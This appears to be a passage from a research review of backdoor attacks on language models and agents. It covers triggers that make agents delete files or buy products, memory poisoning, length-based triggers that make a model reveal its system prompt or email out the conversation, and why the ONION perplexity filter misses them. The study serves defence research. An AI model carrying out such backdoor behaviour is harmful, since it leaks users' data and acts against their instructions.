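Agents often work with files, databases and shops, where an attacker can choose a trigger word that the task requires. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied three such triggers in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*. The string ".txt" made an agent delete text files, "update" made it delete rows of a database, and "sneaker" made it buy Adidas sneakers.

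One test used GPT-2 to rank words by suspicion score, with 0 as the most suspicious. The rare word "cf" had an average rank of 0, while the everyday triggers had an average rank of 20.9 ± 11.2. A filter would typically have to delete about 21 other words before reaching an everyday trigger. Deleting the trigger would also often spoil the request, because a user who wants sneakers, for example, has to mention them.

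Li and colleagues conclude that ONION is ineffective against such attacks, but they don't report a threshold, attack success after filtering, or the lengths of the inputs. Their own defence, ReAgent, checks whether the agent's actions match its stated reasoning and whether that reasoning matches the user's instruction. It doesn't consider fluency.

Some agents save information from one conversation for use in later ones. *MemPoison* (2026) tested a filter that discards a new memory if its overall GPT-2 perplexity is too high. Strict thresholds blocked some cruder attacks, but the study's more natural-looking entries were harder to stop without making the agent noticeably less useful. The filter didn't use leave-one-out scoring, which may suit memories because a short entry causes little dilution and needs to be checked only once, before the agent stores it.

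The same saving is possible for instructions that stay fixed. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) adapts ONION to screen the instructions of a customised coding model before anyone uses it, using a code model called CodeGPT to score them. The filter then doesn't have to run on every prompt, but it can't catch a trigger that arrives later in a user's message.

### When the trigger is the length of the prompt

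*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses the input's length as the trigger, so the words can be ordinary. The backdoors activate when the number of tokens reaches a threshold, falls within a certain range, or equals an exact value. On four small open models, attack success was above 96% for all three versions, and accuracy on other inputs changed little.

A language model can respond to length because it encodes each token's position. To find out which part of this information mattered, Wen and colleagues tested a backdoor that activated at 90 tokens on texts of 30 to 60 tokens. The model gave the attacker's label to 24.2% of them, the share that belonged in that category. Adding the same number to every position did not change this share. Doubling the distances between positions raised it to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%. The backdoor was therefore responding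 to the apparent distances between tokens, which no single word determines.

ONION had no trigger to find. Before filtering, the inputs averaged 100.0 tokens and the attack always worked. Wen and colleagues write their thresholds as negative changes in perplexity, which correspond to suspicion scores of 10, 5 and 2:

| Threshold | Average length after filtering (tokens) | Attack success after filtering (%) |
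|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.4 | 98.9 |
| 5 | 95.8 | 95.8 |
| 2 | 89.9 | 90.5 |

The small fall occurred because shortening the inputs took some of them below the length that activated the backdoor. Wen and colleagues don't give that length, or name the served model or the scoring model for this test.

The model also doesn't learn an exact length cutoff, so an input that is slightly too short may still activate the backdoor. In another test, the backdoor was meant to make the model reveal its system prompt when the input had 64 tokens or more. The model revealed it in 15% of cases at 60 tokens and in every case from 67 tokens on.

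The ONION results also measure false alarms, because every deleted token was harmless. The filter removed 1.6%, 4.2% and 10.1% of the text at the three thresholds. In a 100-token text with a perplexity of 20, the 15-nat example trigger would score 2.3, so only the threshold that removed 10.1% of the text would have caught it.

An ordinary conversation can activate a length backdoor without any attacker taking part. Wen and colleagues trained a model to try to email the conversation to an outsider once it became long enough. They counted how often the model produced the right format for the email command, and how often the command really contained the start of the conversation:

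| Conversation length (tokens) | Trials | Correct format (%) | Conversation included (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 500 to 700 | 46 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| 700 or more | 32 | 78.1 | 75.0 |

The software around the model controls whether an email is actually sent, and may ask the user first. Wen and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept.

ONION was not tested on these conversations, but it would probably offer little protection. Deleting a tenth of a 700-token conversation would leave 630 tokens, a length at which the attack worked less often, but the conversation would soon grow past 700 tokens again. If a backdoor activated at 5,000 tokens, deleting a tenth of a 10,000-token prompt would leave 9,000 tokens, still far more than needed to activate it.

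Wen and colleagues also built a backdoor that activates only when a prompt starts with "cf" and meets a minimum length. A filter could stop it by deleting "cf". But if an attacker set the minimum at several thousand tokens, the backdoor would activate only in prompts where dilution and false alarms make "cf" hardest to find. The ONION test covered only the trigger based on length alone, so we don't know how well the filter would work against the combined trigger.

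Wen and colleagues suggest testing for a suspected length trigger by giving the model similar inputs of different lengths and looking for a sudden change in behaviour.

### Which failures could better scoring repair?

If the filter misses a trigger in a short prompt, dilution is unlikely to be the reason. This makes it possible to separate the problems of long prompts from the problems of looking for odd words at all:

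| Problem | Example | Could better scoring repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 10,001 passes for a 10,000-word prompt | Yes, with windows or by rescoring only the next few words |
| Dilution | A threshold of 5 misses a 15-nat trigger beyond about 40 tokens | Yes, by measuring the total change in surprisal |
| False alarms | One token in ten deleted at a threshold of 2 | Partly, but a stricter threshold misses more triggers |
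| Fluent phrase | "Current year: 2024" | No |
| Style, tone or sentence structure | A hostile request | No |
| Word that the task needs | "Sneaker" in a shopping request | No |
| Trigger spread over turns | Ordinary words in separate messages | No, unless one of them is odd |
| Trigger outside the text | Length or turn number | No |

The first three problems get worse as the prompt grows. The other five exist at any length, and a larger scoring model could make some of them worse because it would predict fluent triggers even more easily.

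Some of these failures have more than one possible explanation. Some of the rare words that ONION missed on UltraChat may have been in long prompts, while others may have scored too low even in short ones. The filter flagged the two-word trigger, "instantly" and "frankly", in about half of the TREC questions but in only a tenth of the Alpaca instructions. Longer instructions would dilute the trigger more, but the two words may also fit better into a general instruction than into a factual question. Without results for each prompt length, we can't separate the effect of length from these other explanations.

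A similar question applies to the agent rankings, because a longer prompt contains more words that can outrank "sneaker". For "dormant", it is unknown whether the filter checked the right part of the conversation.

*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) reports a failure that belongs to neither group. The attack success rate was 99.89% after ONION, and the paper attributes this to how the filter splits text into words.

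### How long were the tested prompts?

Among the studies of generative models in this section, only Wen and colleagues report the length of the inputs that ONION filtered, which averaged 100 tokens. They did not test ONION on their conversations of 700 tokens or more. The news items and single questions in the emotion study probably averaged fewer than 100 tokens.

Tests on older classifiers used slightly longer texts, film reviews of about 230 words. The documents in the TracLLM study were far longer, but that study measured changes in the model's answer, not in fluency.

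Even a test on a chat model may cover only part of what the model reads. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, for example, the GPT-2 perplexity filter scored the user's message but not the system prompt. This is reasonable when the attacker controls only the message, but it doesn't test the filter on the mixture of instructions, documents and logs that makes real prompts difficult to filter.

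Without longer tests, there is no direct support for the earlier estimates of false alarms and trigger scores in 10,000-word prompts, or for any estimate of how many triggers a filter using windows or shortlists would miss at that length.

It is also uncertain how often a missed trigger would do harm. A single "cf" might have less effect in a long text than in a short question, as with some classifier backdoors. If so, a test that reported only attack success after filtering could make the filter look more effective than it is, because some of the attacks would have failed anyway.

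A useful experiment would place the same trigger in prose, code and log prompts of 50, 500, 5,000 and 50,000 tokens. At each length, it would measure attack success without the filter, the trigger's score in nats, and the number of harmless words that score higher. Also testing a fluent phrase such as "Current year: 2024" would show which failures were already present at 50 tokens and which appeared only in longer prompts.
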